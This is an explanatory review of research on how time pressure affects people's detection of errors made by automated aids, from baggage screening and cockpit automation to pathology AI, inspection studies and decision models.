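# Time pressure and error detection in human use of automated tools

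## What it means to check a machine's work in too little time

Time pressure means having less time than one needs, or believes one needs, to do a task to the usual standard. Much work today involves checking an automated aid under time pressure. An automated aid is any system, AI or not, that gives a person a judgement, warning, draft or action to accept or reject, such as a baggage scanner, flight computer, facial recognition system or AI model. Research on this kind of checking comes from psychology, aviation, factory inspection and medicine. The research concerns error detection, which means noticing that an output is wrong, as distinct from explaining or fixing the fault.

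In a study of airport screening, *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) showed 45 novices X-ray images of bags, half of which held a gun or a knife. In half of the trials, a computer first gave its verdict, a green circle for "no threat" or a red one for "threat". Participants then had five or ten seconds, depending on their group, to search the greyed-out image by moving a small window over it with the mouse. The computer was right 85% of the time. In each block of 60 bags, it raised eight false alarms and missed one weapon. If a participant didn't press a key in time, the answer counted as "no threat".

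The five-second group judged 83.7% of the bags correctly and the ten-second group 90.4%, so having less time reduced accuracy. Someone who runs a checkpoint would also want to know whether the five-second group relied more on the red and green circles, and whether it let through more of the weapons that the machine had missed. The percentage correct doesn't answer either question.

### Forms of haste

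A task with a deadline has a time constraint, but time pressure exists only if the deadline makes the person feel a need to cope with limited time. *How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making*, a study of people searching the literature for answers to clinical questions, takes this distinction from the researchers Lisa Ordóñez and Lehman Benson. In earlier work, such a question had taken 6.1 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 3.1 minutes. The experimenters therefore expected limits of three, six and nine minutes to create pressure on about 84%, 50% and 16% of the questions.

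*Time-pressure perception and decision making*, by Ordóñez, Benson and Pittarello, compares a ratio model, a difference model and a relative difference model of how strong the pressure feels for a given shortfall. A shortfall of five seconds gives the same difference in a ten-second task as in a hundred-second one, but a very different ratio.

Time pressure at work takes several forms, and the form determines what a checker can do about it. A deadline per item, as in the baggage experiment, prevents the checker from saving time on an easy bag to spend on a hard one. A quota per shift allows this, but the checker may have to rush near the end. In machine-paced work, the equipment sets the time per item, and items move on even if the inspector has not yet judged them. A queue sets no limit, but it lets the checker see the delay that each extra second causes.

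Haste can also exist with no change in the clock. DeDonno and Demaree (2008), in *Perceived time pressure and the Iowa Gambling Task*, told 163 students to pick each card within two seconds in a gambling game with good and bad decks. One group heard that this was usually enough time to learn the game, the other that it usually was not. Over 100 cards the first group took on average 22 more cards from the good decks than from the bad ones, and the second group only 9 more. (The message may have discouraged people as well as hurried them, and the experiment cannot separate the two.)

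Pilots know time pressure as "hurry-up syndrome". *Hurry-Up in the Cockpit* (2007), a bulletin from NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), defines the syndrome as a perceived or actual need to rush, for any reason. The Flight Safety Foundation (1993) had used a narrower definition, under which the syndrome occurs only when the need to hurry degrades a pilot's performance. The narrower definition is awkward for research because it includes harm, so a study that uses it can't test whether hurrying is harmful.

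Time pressure often occurs together with heavy workload, fatigue and long watches, and experiments need to separate them. Workload is how much a task demands of a person. It can be high without a time limit, as with a cluttered X-ray image, or low with only two seconds to look, as with an empty suitcase. Fatigue comes from hours worked or sleep lost, whatever the pace. On a long watch, people detect fewer rare signals as the hours pass (the vigilance decrement), even with ample time for each one. A screener at the end of a holiday shift may face all of these at once, so it is hard to tell from workplace records which of them caused an error.

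### From looking to acting

To catch an automated tool's error, a person has to look at the right evidence, notice that it conflicts with the output, decide that the output is wrong rather than their own reading of the evidence, and act before it is too late. A shortage of time can disrupt any of these steps.

When a bag held no weapon, participants with five seconds uncovered less of the image before answering than those with ten. The aid also shortened the search of weapon-free bags, independently of the time limit. Time pressure also made people rely on their expectations about where a weapon would be. Seventy per cent of the weapons lay in the same quarter of the image, and the five-second group was 4.8 percentage points more accurate on those than on weapons elsewhere, while the ten-second group did equally well on both.

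Noticing is harder to observe directly. When a weapon was present, both groups uncovered about the same amount of the image, but the hurried group moved the window faster and missed more weapons. Presumably they moved it over some weapons too quickly to recognise them.

Judging also takes time. A screener who sees an odd shape in an item the machine has cleared must decide whether to accept the machine's result, and accepting it is easiest. Formal models treat this step as evidence building up until it reaches the threshold for a decision.

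The checker also needs time to act. A participant who finds the knife after 4.9 seconds but doesn't press the key in time is recorded as having missed it. The rule for unfinished items therefore partly determines which kind of error haste produces. In the baggage experiment, a bag passed if the participant responded too late. At a checkpoint that held every undecided bag for a hand search, the same slowness would delay passengers by some minutes but let no weapon through.

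### Errors that come with an aid

The vocabulary for these failures comes largely from aviation. In the 1990s the psychologists Kathleen Mosier, of NASA's Ames Research Center, and Linda Skitka studied how people use cockpit aids. They coined the term automation bias for the tendency to let an aid's output replace one's own search for information. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, separates two errors that can follow. An omission error is missing a problem because the aid did not flag it. A commission error is following an aid's wrong advice, either without checking it or despite having contrary evidence in view. Passing a bag with a gun in it because the circle was green would be an omission error, and stopping a harmless bag because the circle was red would be a commission error.

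People without an aid also miss events, so a comparison group is needed to show that an aid causes errors. In Skitka's first study, eighty students completed simulated flights, using a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map for 100 events that required a response. Half of the students had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended what to do, but it failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction at six others. The aided students missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while the unaided students missed 0.18. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the experimenters had told them that the gauges and map were always accurate and that the aid was not.

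Complacency, a related idea, is monitoring an automated system less often than its failure rate warrants. Raja Parasuraman, another psychologist who worked on aviation, did much to make it measurable in experiments. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, find that definitions generally agree on three features: a person monitors an automated system, does so less often than some standard requires, and performs worse as a result. The last feature raises the same problem as hurry-up syndrome, because if complacency exists only where someone has missed an error, it cannot explain why people miss errors. Some researchers therefore compare a person's monitoring with an optimal rate, which avoids the circularity but requires them to work out that rate.

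Calling people complacent can also be unfair. Merritt and colleagues report that complacency depends on the aid's reliability only when people have other tasks to do at the same time. People who turn from a reliable aid to their own unfinished work may be acting rationally. Alberdi et al. (2009) similarly object that the term "over-reliance" can misdescribe the causes of an omission error and so lead managers to choose training or new procedures that do not address them. The term is safest when it describes only the behaviour of following the aid when it is wrong, without implying a cause.

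### Sensitivity and criterion

A baggage screener who calls every bag dangerous catches all the dangerous bags but doesn't distinguish them from safe ones. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics for yes-or-no judgements, therefore measures two aspects of performance separately. Sensitivity is how well a person tells faulty items from sound ones, regardless of any bias towards one answer. The criterion is how much evidence the person requires before calling an item faulty.

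Both come from the hit rate H, the share of faulty items that the person calls faulty, and the false-alarm rate F, the share of sound items that the person calls faulty. The function z converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.9) is 1.28. Sensitivity, written d′, and the criterion c are then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

An inspector with 90% hits and 10% false alarms has a sensitivity (d′) of 1.28 + 1.28 = 2.56 and a criterion (c) of 0, which means no bias toward accepting or rejecting items. If hurrying lowers hits to 80% and leaves false alarms at 10%, d′ falls to 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12 and c rises to 0.22. The inspector is then worse at telling the items apart and also stricter about when to reject one. If only the criterion had moved to 0.22, hits would have fallen to about 86% and false alarms to about 7%. Changing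 the instructions might correct a shifted criterion, but restoring lost sensitivity probably requires more time or a better image.

In the baggage experiment, sensitivity, measured with a close relative of d′, was 2.81 with ten seconds and 1.96 with five. The criterion was −0.244 with ten seconds and −0.048 with five, where negative values mean a leaning towards "threat". Rieger and colleagues conclude that hurried people required more evidence before they reported a weapon. Some of the difference in criterion may come from the scoring, because every bag that timed out was recorded as "no threat", and presumably more bags timed out with five seconds than with ten. One participant in the hurried group never pressed the "no threat" key on a weapon-free bag and instead let the time run out.

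A criterion measured in the laboratory, meaning people's leaning towards one answer, also doesn't carry over to the job. Half of the images in this experiment contained a weapon, but weapons are rare at a real checkpoint. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, which describes a similar experiment with the same share of weapons, points out that changing this share alters the criterion but not detection performance.

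### Measures of reliance

Reliance is how far a person's final decision follows the aid. Where the answer is a number, researchers can collect an estimate before and after the person sees the advice, and calculate the weight of advice:

(final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Weight of advice measures how far a person moves from their first estimate toward the advice they receive. It is 0 if the advice changed nothing and 1 if the person adopted it completely. For example, a pathologist who estimates that 40% of the cells in an image are tumour cells, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 50% has a weight of advice of 0.5.

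*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment of this kind with 28 pathology experts and discusses the measure's weaknesses. The measure is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice. People who move away from the advice score below 0 and people who overshoot it score above 1. Researchers often clip such scores to the 0–1 range, which can hide the true size of the effect. A more basic limit is that the formula leaves out the correct answer, so for the same advice, moving from 40% to 60% gets the same score whether the right figure is 60% or 40%.

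Finding blunders requires looking at aid-wrong trials, in which the aid's output is incorrect. One measure counts how often people switch from a right answer to the aid's wrong one. Medical researchers call these switches accepted negative consultations, and Rosbach and colleagues put their rate at about 7%. The opposite measure is the share of aid-wrong trials in which the person keeps a right answer.

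The rate at which checkers give up right answers for an aid's wrong ones depends heavily on which cases are in the denominator. Suppose an aid is wrong on 10 of 100 cases, and the checker first answers 8 of those 10 correctly but then switches to the aid's answer on 4 of those 8. The 4 switches are 4% of all cases, but half of the cases in which the checker was right at first and the aid was wrong.

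The pathologists gave their unaided estimates at least two weeks before their aided ones. People who estimate the same thing twice rarely give exactly the same answer, so a few of the switches might have happened without the AI. Also, many people who check a machine's work on the job never form a first answer, because the machine's output is already on the screen.

### Why overall accuracy misleads

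Suppose an aid errs on 5 of 100 items. With enough time, a checker catches four of the errors and leaves the 95 correct outputs alone, so 99 final answers are right. In a hurry, the same checker catches only one error, and 96 final answers are right. Accuracy drops by only three points, which could be mistaken for noise in a small experiment, but the share of the aid's errors that the checker misses rises from one in five to four in five.

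Accuracy can even go up under time pressure. If an unhurried checker corrects four of the aid's errors but wrongly overrules four of its correct outputs, the final total is 95 correct outputs. A hurried checker who corrects one error and changes nothing else ends up with 96.

Skitka's students show the same split, although her study varied the presence of the aid and not the time. Across all 100 events the aided group got 88.67 right and the unaided group 83.68, so by the usual yardstick the aid was a success. But the aided students' total consists of 83.03 right out of the 88 events on which the aid worked, and 5.64 out of the 12 on which it failed. They responded to 59% of the unannounced events, against 97% for students with no aid. (Skitka's discussion gives 65% for the aided group, but 2.44 misses in six works out at 59%.)

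Studies therefore need to test separately whether haste lowers overall accuracy, whether it makes people follow the aid more, and whether it makes them miss more of the aid's errors. Haste did lower the baggage screeners' accuracy, but Rieger and colleagues found no sign that the five-second group depended on the aid more. Their experiment can show little about whether haste makes people miss the most dangerous errors, weapons that the aid had passed, because each participant encountered only two.

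The pathologists responded differently. Under a time limit, they gave more weight to the AI's estimates but switched from a right answer to a wrong one no more often than without one. However, the wrong answers they did accept were further from the truth. Time pressure therefore made them worse at catching the AI's errors if judged by the size of the errors they accepted, but not if judged by the number.

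## Models of how haste lets errors through

Models of decision-making can explain mixed results like the pathologists' because they treat haste as a change in how fast people work, what they look at, or how much evidence they want before answering. The models differ on which of these haste affects, so they make different predictions about whether a hurried checker will accept a machine's mistakes.

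### Working faster, dropping information, changing strategy

Suppose a clerk has half the usual time to check ten figures in a machine-written brief against their source documents. She can check all ten faster (acceleration), check only the most important ones (filtering), or change her method by reading the brief without the sources and approving it unless something looks odd.

*The effects of time pressure on managerial decision making* (Maule and Summers, 2016) reviews laboratory evidence for all three responses. Ben Zur and Breznitz, for example, found that hurried people filtered by concentrating on negative information, while other researchers found that they concentrated on positive information. Maule and Summers reconcile these results by arguing that people keep whichever information is more important to the task.

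John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson studied how time pressure changes people's decision strategies. With ample time, people often examine every option fully and let a strength in one respect make up for a weakness in another. When time is short, they tend to switch to a simpler rule that considers only some options or features. This can be sensible, because someone who runs out of time is better off knowing a little about several good options than a lot about one. Payne and his colleagues also proposed that people first speed up, then filter information, and change strategy only if that doesn't save enough time.

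The three responses produce different patterns of checking and missed errors. If the clerk only speeds up, she opens as many documents as before, and the errors she misses are spread across all ten figures. If she filters, she misses errors mainly in the figures she thought unimportant. If she stops opening the documents, she misses even an obvious mismatch, and her checking drops suddenly at some deadline instead of declining gradually as it would under the other two responses. A record of which documents she opened would therefore be evidence against at least one of these accounts. The baggage screeners showed two of the patterns. With less time, they searched less of the harmless bags but moved faster over the bags with weapons.

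In an earlier experiment by Maule and colleagues, people who accelerated more filtered less, as if each person had chosen one response. Maule and Summers later asked 220 experienced managers about a recent rushed decision and got 209 usable answers. In contrast to the experiment, managers who reported more filtering also reported more acceleration (a correlation of 0.38). Managers also reported working longer, which was among the most common responses, and getting other people to help. Laboratory experiments usually rule out both. However, the survey relied on memory, and managers with very tight deadlines might have reported more of every response, which would produce positive correlations even if each response partly replaced another.

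### Narrowed attention and saved effort

In 1959 the psychologist J. A. Easterbrook proposed that emotional arousal reduces the range of cues a person uses, and that the person stops using peripheral cues first. Losing these cues helps if they were distractions, but with more arousal the person starts to lose cues the task requires.

*Aligning Human-Agent Teamwork Plans With Human Factors in Time-Critical Decision Making* (Neerincx, van der Mijn and Barnhoorn, 2026), a review, describes a similar effect of time pressure: attention narrows toward whatever stands out. In many checking jobs the machine's verdict stands out most, like a red circle beside a grey X-ray, so narrowing would increase reliance on the aid. But if the verdict were in small type in a corner, narrowing should make hurried people overlook it and rely on it less. An experimenter could test this by moving the verdict. If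 hurried people missed prominent and obscure cues equally, that would count against the theory. Researchers have to decide beforehand which cues are central, because otherwise they could call any cue that people miss "peripheral" and no result would contradict the theory.

Both narrowing and filtering would explain why the hurried screeners did better on weapons in the usual place than on weapons elsewhere. But filtering is a choice, so paying screeners for finding weapons in unusual places should bring their attention back to those places. If narrowing is an involuntary effect of arousal, payment should help much less.

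The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel argued in a 2009 book that, in all kinds of work, people and organisations constantly give up some thoroughness to save time and effort. He called this the efficiency-thoroughness trade-off. People tell themselves that something looks fine, that it is normally fine, or that somebody else has checked it or will check it later. Hollnagel argued that these shortcuts usually work, but that the same habits also contribute to accidents. An automated aid gives people another reason to take these shortcuts, because its output looks like a check that someone has already made.

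The principle predicts that hurried people first drop the checks that seldom find anything, such as checks on a reliable machine's output. The principle is hard to refute because almost any lapse looks like a trade-off afterwards. It would count against the principle if people skipped the same checks when they had plenty of time and nothing else to do, or if hurried people dropped their most productive checks first.

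### Evidence that builds up to a boundary

Evidence-accumulation models represent caution as a number. The best known, the drift-diffusion model, covers choices between two answers, such as "faulty" and "sound". A running total of evidence starts somewhere between two boundaries, one for each answer. The total moves under the combined effect of random noise and drift, a steady push toward the correct answer that is stronger when the evidence is clearer. When the total reaches a boundary, the person gives that answer.

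The distance to the boundaries represents caution. Distant boundaries make answers slow but accurate, because the noise has time to cancel out. Haste brings the boundaries closer, so a run of misleading noise can more easily carry the total to the wrong one. The model can represent an automated aid by starting the total nearer to the boundary for the aid's answer.

If the correct answer's boundary is at +a and the wrong answer's at −a, with drift v, noise s and starting point x, the chance of a correct answer is:

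P = [1 − exp(−2v(a + x)/s²)] / [1 − exp(−4va/s²)]

The numbers in this example are chosen for simplicity and not fitted to anyone's behaviour. Drift and noise are both 1, and the head start is 0.4, so the starting point x is +0.4 when the aid is right and −0.4 when it is wrong. The aid is right 90% of the time. A careful person has boundaries at 1 and a hurried person has them at 0.5.

| How the aid enters | Boundaries | Correct when aid is right | Correct when aid is wrong | Correct overall | Agrees with aid |
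|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 1 | – | – | 88% | – |
| No aid | 0.5 | – | – | 73% | – |
| Head start of 0.4 | 1 | 96% | 71% | 93% | 89% |
| Head start of 0.4 | 0.5 | 97% | 21% | 89% | 95% |
| Added to the evidence | 1 | 96% | 71% | 93% | 89% |
| Added to the evidence | 0.5 | 82% | 61% | 80% | 78% |

With the head start, haste lowers overall accuracy by only four points, against fifteen for a person with no aid. But the hurried person now misses 79% of the aid's errors, up from 29%, and is slightly less accurate overall than the aid would be alone. A manager who looked only at the four-point drop could wrongly conclude that the aid protects people from the effects of haste. When the aid is wrong and the boundaries are at 1, the total has to travel 0.6 to reach the wrong answer and 1.4 to reach the right one. With the boundaries at 0.5, those distances fall to 0.1 and 0.9, so a tiny amount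 of noise is enough to make the person accept the aid's mistake.

These results depend on the head start staying at 0.4 when the boundaries move closer together. If it shrank in proportion, to 0.2, the hurried person would be right on 52% of the aid's errors instead of 21%, and would agree with the aid less often than the careful person does.

In the last two rows of the table, the person instead treats the aid's advice as further evidence, which arrives throughout the decision. The advice raises the drift from 1 to 1.55 when the aid is right and lowers it to 0.45 when the aid is wrong. This gives the same percentages as the head start for a careful person, but nearly the opposite result for a hurried one. Overall accuracy falls much further, but the hurried person follows the aid less and still catches most of its errors, because the advice had less time to build up. So an experimenter who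 tests only unhurried people can't tell from their choices how haste will change their reliance on the aid.

Some findings suggest that people do use advice as evidence. *Automated decision aids* (2023) reports an experiment in which people judged whether aircraft were on course for a conflict, with an aid that was right 75% or 95% of the time. In the fitted model, people accumulated evidence directly from the more reliable aid's advice, and did so more if they trusted it more. They treated the less reliable aid mainly as an adviser. When people answered correctly despite wrong advice, they took longer than on matched trials without an aid. Both accounts in the table predict this delay, so it doesn't favor either one.

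An aid may also change how cautious people are. In *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues (2025) asked 46 people online to agree or disagree with advice about whether X-rays showed a fracture. The advice supposedly came either from an AI or from other participants. People answered 90 milliseconds more slowly when they believed an AI had given the advice. In the fitted model, this delay was due to more distant boundaries, and starting preferences were the same for both advisers. A tight deadline might remove that extra caution, but the experiment did not compare deadlines.

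*Knowing When to Move* (2026), a review of 28 publications that use such models to study road users, warns that different combinations of drift, boundaries and starting point can fit the same data almost equally well. It is safer to vary the deadline and the aid's correctness separately and see which errors people make, as researchers have done with face matching.

### How long a check is worth making

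The drift-diffusion model describes a judgement about evidence that is already in view. A checker often has to find the fault first. In the simplest model of search, the chance of finding a fault within t seconds, if there is one, is:

1 − exp(−t/T)

Here T is the average time needed to find the fault. If T is ten seconds, a checker finds 39% of faults in five seconds, 63% in ten and 86% in twenty. The law holds when the checker searches at random, so that each further second brings the same chance of finding a fault not yet found. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, traces the law to Bernard Koopman's search theory of the 1940s and applies it to people who check AI output.

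The law makes it possible to calculate how long a check is worth making. Let p be the share of the machine's outputs that contain a fault, L the loss from each fault that gets through, and c the cost of a second of checking. A check of t seconds then has an expected cost of:

ct + pL exp(−t/T)

The first term is the checking time and the second is the expected loss from a missed fault. One more second costs c and reduces the expected loss by about (pL/T) exp(−t/T). The checker should continue as long as the reduction is larger than the cost, and stop when they are equal, which happens at:

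t* = T ln(pL/(cT))

If pL is smaller than cT, even the first second of checking costs more than it saves, so no check is worthwhile. *The optimum speed of visual inspection using a random search strategy* (1992) balanced the same two costs to set working speeds for inspectors.

Suppose T is 10 seconds, L is 600 and c is 1, so that missing a fault is as bad as spending ten minutes on checking. If the machine makes errors in 5% of its outputs, the best checking time is 11 seconds per output, which catches 67% of the faults. If it makes errors in 2%, the best time is 1.8 seconds, which catches 17%. When the error rate is below 1 in 60, it is best not to check.

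When the machine's error rate falls from 5% to 2%, the checker uses the whole improvement to save time, so 1 in 60 of all outputs still goes out with an undetected fault. Lijo shows that this holds generally for a checker who knows the error rate and follows the formula, until the machine is good enough to need no checking.

In the formula, haste raises c, the cost per second of checking. If c doubles because people are waiting, the best checking time at an error rate of 5% falls from 11 seconds to 4. A checker who stops at 4 seconds finds only 33% of the errors and misses twice as many as before, but is still behaving rationally. A rise in missed errors under time pressure is therefore not in itself evidence of automation bias or any other bias.

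Four seconds would be a mistake, however, if the checker chose it because she believed the machine was twice as reliable as it is. It would also be too short, counting everyone's losses, if she ignored half of the loss because it falls on someone else, such as a patient or the next department. The formula depends only on the ratio of pL to c, so halving p, halving L and doubling c all give the same checking time. An employer therefore can't tell by watching her whether she has good reason to hurry, is misinformed or is indifferent to other people's losses. He would have to correct her belief about the error rate, or make her answerable for the losses, and see whether she slows down.

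These causes also need different remedies. If a checker believes the error rate is 2% when it is really 5%, she checks each item for 1.8 seconds instead of 11. This saves about 9 seconds per item, but the extra missed faults do as much harm as losing 15 seconds, so the net loss is about 6 seconds. Telling her the true rate would fix this, but it wouldn't help a checker who already knows the rate and has too many items waiting.

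Lijo derives a general formula for this loss. A checker who believes the error rate is m times lower than it is, but still checks a little, loses T(m − 1 − ln m) per item. The loss is 6.7T when the checker underestimates the rate tenfold, but only 1.4T when the checker overestimates it tenfold. A checker who is unsure of the rate should therefore err on the side of checking too long.

Lijo tested the effect of wrong beliefs about the error rate, using an AI model rather than people. The model reviewed draft financial briefs, 30% of which contained a wrong figure, and could look up the original figures one line at a time. When Lijo told it the true error rate, it let no wrong figures through. When he told it the rate was 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of the briefs. It corrected every error its lookups exposed, so the false belief let errors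 through by reducing how much the model checked. The result supports the reasoning in the formula but can't show that people behave this way, especially as the model's instructions stated the costs of lookups and errors.

In another part of the test, Lijo told the model the true error rate and varied it. The model looked up either everything or nothing in 96% of those reviews, whereas the formula predicts checks of intermediate length. All-or-nothing checking would be the best policy under a different law of search, in which faults are found at a steady rate until the scan is complete. This law applies when someone scans an item in a fixed order and never looks at the same place twice. If a 20-second scan finds every fault and the error rate is 5%, each second of scanning reduces the expected loss by 1.5. The whole scan is then worth doing if a second is valued at 1, but not worth starting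 if a second is valued at 2, so a small increase in haste could end checking altogether.

In *A test of economic models of stopping policy in visual search*, Drury and Chi (1995) found that students inspecting circuit boards came closer to this pattern than to random search. But inspectors do not optimise perfectly. In a harder task that combined search with judgement, the ten subjects of *Limits to human optimization in inspection performance* (2001) often used simple rules, such as always stopping after one scan.

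### More items than reviewer hours

A checker can choose the best length for each check only if there is enough time for all the items, because the number of items multiplied by the review time per item can't exceed the reviewers' total time. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) applies this limit to work such as patent examination, where anyone may submit material and AI makes it easier to produce. In December 2025 the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications, about 2.7 times as many as the month before, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting.

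The search law can be used to estimate how many errors an overloaded reviewer will miss. Suppose a reviewer has seven hours, or 25,200 seconds, and the machine errs on 5% of items. If 2,100 items arrive, she can spend 12 seconds on each and will catch about 73 of the 105 errors. If 6,300 items arrive, she can spend only 4 seconds on each and will catch about 104 of the 315. Tripling the number of items therefore increases missed errors almost sevenfold, from about 32 to 211. A manager who counts only the errors caught would see an improvement, because that number rises from 73 to 104.

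When the limit is exceeded, reviewers can check everything briefly or check some items properly and let the rest through. Under the random-search law, spreading the time evenly catches more faults, because the first seconds on each item find the most. But this changes if each item takes time to open and understand before the search begins. If that takes two seconds, a reviewer would catch about 57 faults by giving every item 4 seconds, and about 66 by giving 2,100 items 12 seconds each and leaving the other 4,200 unchecked.

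Naito cites evidence that reviewers who are short of time tend to become lenient. When patent examiners are promoted, they get fewer hours per application, and afterwards they search less and grant more patents, which are less often valid. If the volume keeps growing, hiring more reviewers only delays the overload. At a growth rate of 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers delays it by 2.6 years. Naito describes the limit as an uncalibrated hypothesis about institutions. The multiplication is beyond dispute, but nobody has measured how much time a proper review takes in most of these fields. Until someone does, institutions can't use the limit to tell when they have passed the danger point.

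### Stress, learning and shared blind spots

In these models, haste changes how long people look at the evidence or how much of it they require, but not how well they read it. Stress may make them read it less well. Neerincx and colleagues report that stress can impair memory and make people stick with their first choice, and that it can begin before the deadline arrives. In the drift-diffusion model, stress would then weaken the drift, while haste moves the boundaries closer. A manager who relaxed the deadline but left people anxious would recover only part of the lost accuracy.

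The models also take the checker's belief about the error rate as given, but in practice she has to learn the rate, often only from the errors she catches. Suppose the true rate is 5% and she begins with the best check of 11 seconds. She catches two-thirds of the faults, so she sees an error rate of 3.3%. If she takes this for the true rate, her best check is 7 seconds, which catches half of the faults and makes the rate look like 2.5%. She then cuts the check to 4 seconds, sees a rate of 1.7%, and concludes that checking isn't worthwhile. She has followed the formula correctly at each step, but she stops checking while the true rate is still 5%. Under time pressure, she would begin with a shorter check and so start later in this sequence. She can correct her estimate only by learning about the faults she missed, for instance from a second, thorough inspection of a sample. To be 95% confident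 that the error rate is below 1 in 60, she would need a thorough inspection to find no faults in about 180 randomly chosen outputs.

The worked examples also assume that the items the machine gets wrong are as easy for a person to judge as the items it gets right. But people and machines may fail on the same items, such as a blurred photograph or a weapon seen edge-on. If the drift on the machine's errors were 0.5 instead of 1, the careful person in the head-start example would be right on 52% of them rather than 71%, and the hurried person on 15% rather than 21%.

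People miss some faults however long they look. *What probability distribution describes search?* (2019) reports that soldiers searching for targets often fail to find them even with unlimited time, so the detection rate levels off below 100%. If a checker could see only 60% of the machine's errors, the best checking time in the example would fall from 11 seconds to 6, and the checker would find 27% of all the errors. A second checker would add little if both had the same blind spots. The paper calculates large gains from having several observers, but it assumes that they succeed or fail independently, and it acknowledges conflicting evidence on that assumption.

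## Experiments on industrial inspection and the monitoring of machines

Researchers have studied factory inspectors since the early twentieth century, and these studies provide some of the clearest evidence on how time relates to missed faults. Inspectors check items that machines have made, but the machines do not indicate which items are faulty. Inspection experiments can therefore show how haste affects accuracy and missed faults, but not whether it makes people follow an automated aid. Experiments on people who monitor automated systems address that question more directly.

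### Time per item and missed faults

The engineer Colin Drury described seven studies in *The effect of speed of working on industrial inspection accuracy* (1973). Inspectors with more time per item rejected more of the faulty items, but also more of the sound ones. The results were similar whatever the product. The products included coins, glass bottles, food and sheet glass, according to Embrey (1976), in *Signal Detection Theory in the Analysis and Optimisation of Industrial Inspection Tasks*.

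*Studies of Visual Inspection* (Schoonard, Gould and Miller, 1973) gives detailed figures for nine women who inspected computer chips at IBM and had at least six months' experience. They looked at chips through a microscope, much as they did at work, and accepted or rejected each one. Eighteen per cent of the chips had a visible fault. The inspectors normally took a few seconds per chip, but for the experiment they also worked at double speed and at three slower speeds, judging 792 chips at each. A device with two pointers showed them whether they were keeping pace.

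| Time per chip | Faulty chips accepted | Sound chips rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Half the normal time | 29.6% | 1.8% |
| Normal | 23.2% | 2.2% |
| 1.5 times normal | 16.5% | 2.1% |
| Twice normal | 18.0% | 3.1% |
| Three times normal | 16.4% | 2.6% |

Taking 50% longer cut misses by almost seven percentage points, but taking even longer didn't reduce them further. Under the random-search law, someone who misses 23% of faults at normal speed should miss 48% in half the time and about 1% in triple the time. The inspectors' results were far from both figures. At every speed they accepted at least 16% of the faulty chips, so lack of time can't have been the main reason for their misses. Disagreement about what counted as a fault explained some of them. When Schoonard and colleagues left out 27 borderline chips, misses at normal speed fell from 23.2% to 16.5%.

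Other inspectors also miss many faults when they have plenty of time. *Visual Inspection Reliability Study* (See, 2014) gives preliminary results for experienced inspectors of foil tabs used in nuclear weapons. They took about a minute per tab, and their accuracy still ranged from about 10% to 90% depending on the type of defect. Error rates of 20% to 30% are typical of complex inspection tasks, according to See, Drury and colleagues, in *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century*.

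At IBM, the effect of haste depended heavily on the type of fault. At double speed, the inspectors still found missing drops of solder and faults at the chip's edge about as often as before. But they missed more than 85% of the faults where parts of the circuit pattern touched or had narrowed, up from 56%. These faults were hard to see, though they needed little judgement once seen. If an automated tool makes mostly subtle errors, an average over easy and hard faults will understate how many more errors people miss when they check its work in haste.

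Each inspector would tend to miss more if she sped up, but a supervisor who compared fast inspectors with slow ones might conclude that speed does no harm. In a separate eye-tracking experiment at IBM, the two most accurate of five inspectors spent an average of 2.6 seconds on each picture of a chip, and the two least accurate spent 4.0 seconds. Good inspectors may simply be faster, though five people are too few to establish much.

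### Why misses rise more than false alarms

Drury explained the pattern by dividing inspection into two stages. The inspector searches until she finds something suspicious, then decides whether it is a fault. If time runs out during the search, she accepts the item, which is correct if the item is sound and a miss if it is faulty.

Suppose every item has one suspicious spot, which is a real fault in the faulty items and a harmless mark in the sound ones. When the inspector finds the spot, she rejects the item 90% of the time if it is faulty and 5% of the time if it is sound. If she has time to find 90% of the spots, she misses 19% of the faulty items and rejects 4.5% of the sound ones. If she has time to find only 60%, she misses 46% of the faulty items and rejects 3% of the sound ones.

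This inspector judges each spot exactly as she did before, so the usual formulas would be misleading. They show her sensitivity (d′) falling from 2.57 to 1.98 and her criterion (c) rising from 0.41 to 0.89, as if she now wanted much more evidence before rejecting anything. The hurried baggage screeners' apparent change of criterion could have a similar cause, since they seem to have moved past some weapons without recognising them. Telling people to reject items on less evidence would not help much if they had never noticed the fault.

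The same calculation for the IBM inspectors gives a sensitivity of 2.63 at double speed, 2.75 at normal speed and 2.90 at the slower speeds. The criterion falls from 0.78 to 0.64 to 0.49. These figures pool nine people and several kinds of fault, so the direction of the changes matters more than their size. Schoonard and colleagues found no reliable effect of speed on false alarms alone, but the inspectors tended to reject more chips overall when they worked slowly.

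When the IBM inspectors doubled their speed, the share of faulty chips among those they accepted rose from 4.8% to 6.1%. They also rejected fewer chips, about 14% of the total instead of 15%, which a manager could mistake for better manufacturing.

### Who sets the pace

Machine-paced work can cause errors even if the average time per item is adequate. Embrey cites a 1964 study by Sury in which people performed worse when a machine paced them at the same rate they had kept on their own. One likely reason is that some items need more time than others. If half of the items need one second and half need three, an inspector who sets her own pace can finish them all at an average of two seconds each. On a line that allows two seconds per item, she will have time to spare on the easy items but won't finish any of the hard ones.

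In a 1975 experiment, McFarling and Heimstra had people inspect 255 slides of printed circuits in 52 minutes, or about 12 seconds per slide. Half worked at a fixed pace set by the machine, and the others chose their own pace but tried to finish within the 52 minutes. Schlegel and Beneke (1986) report in *A Study of Self-Paced and Machine-Paced Inspection* that the self-paced people found more defects and rated the task as less uncomfortable. Embrey adds that as the circuits became more complex, decision times increased more for self-paced people than for machine-paced people. This fits the idea that self-paced people saved time on easy slides and used it on hard ones.

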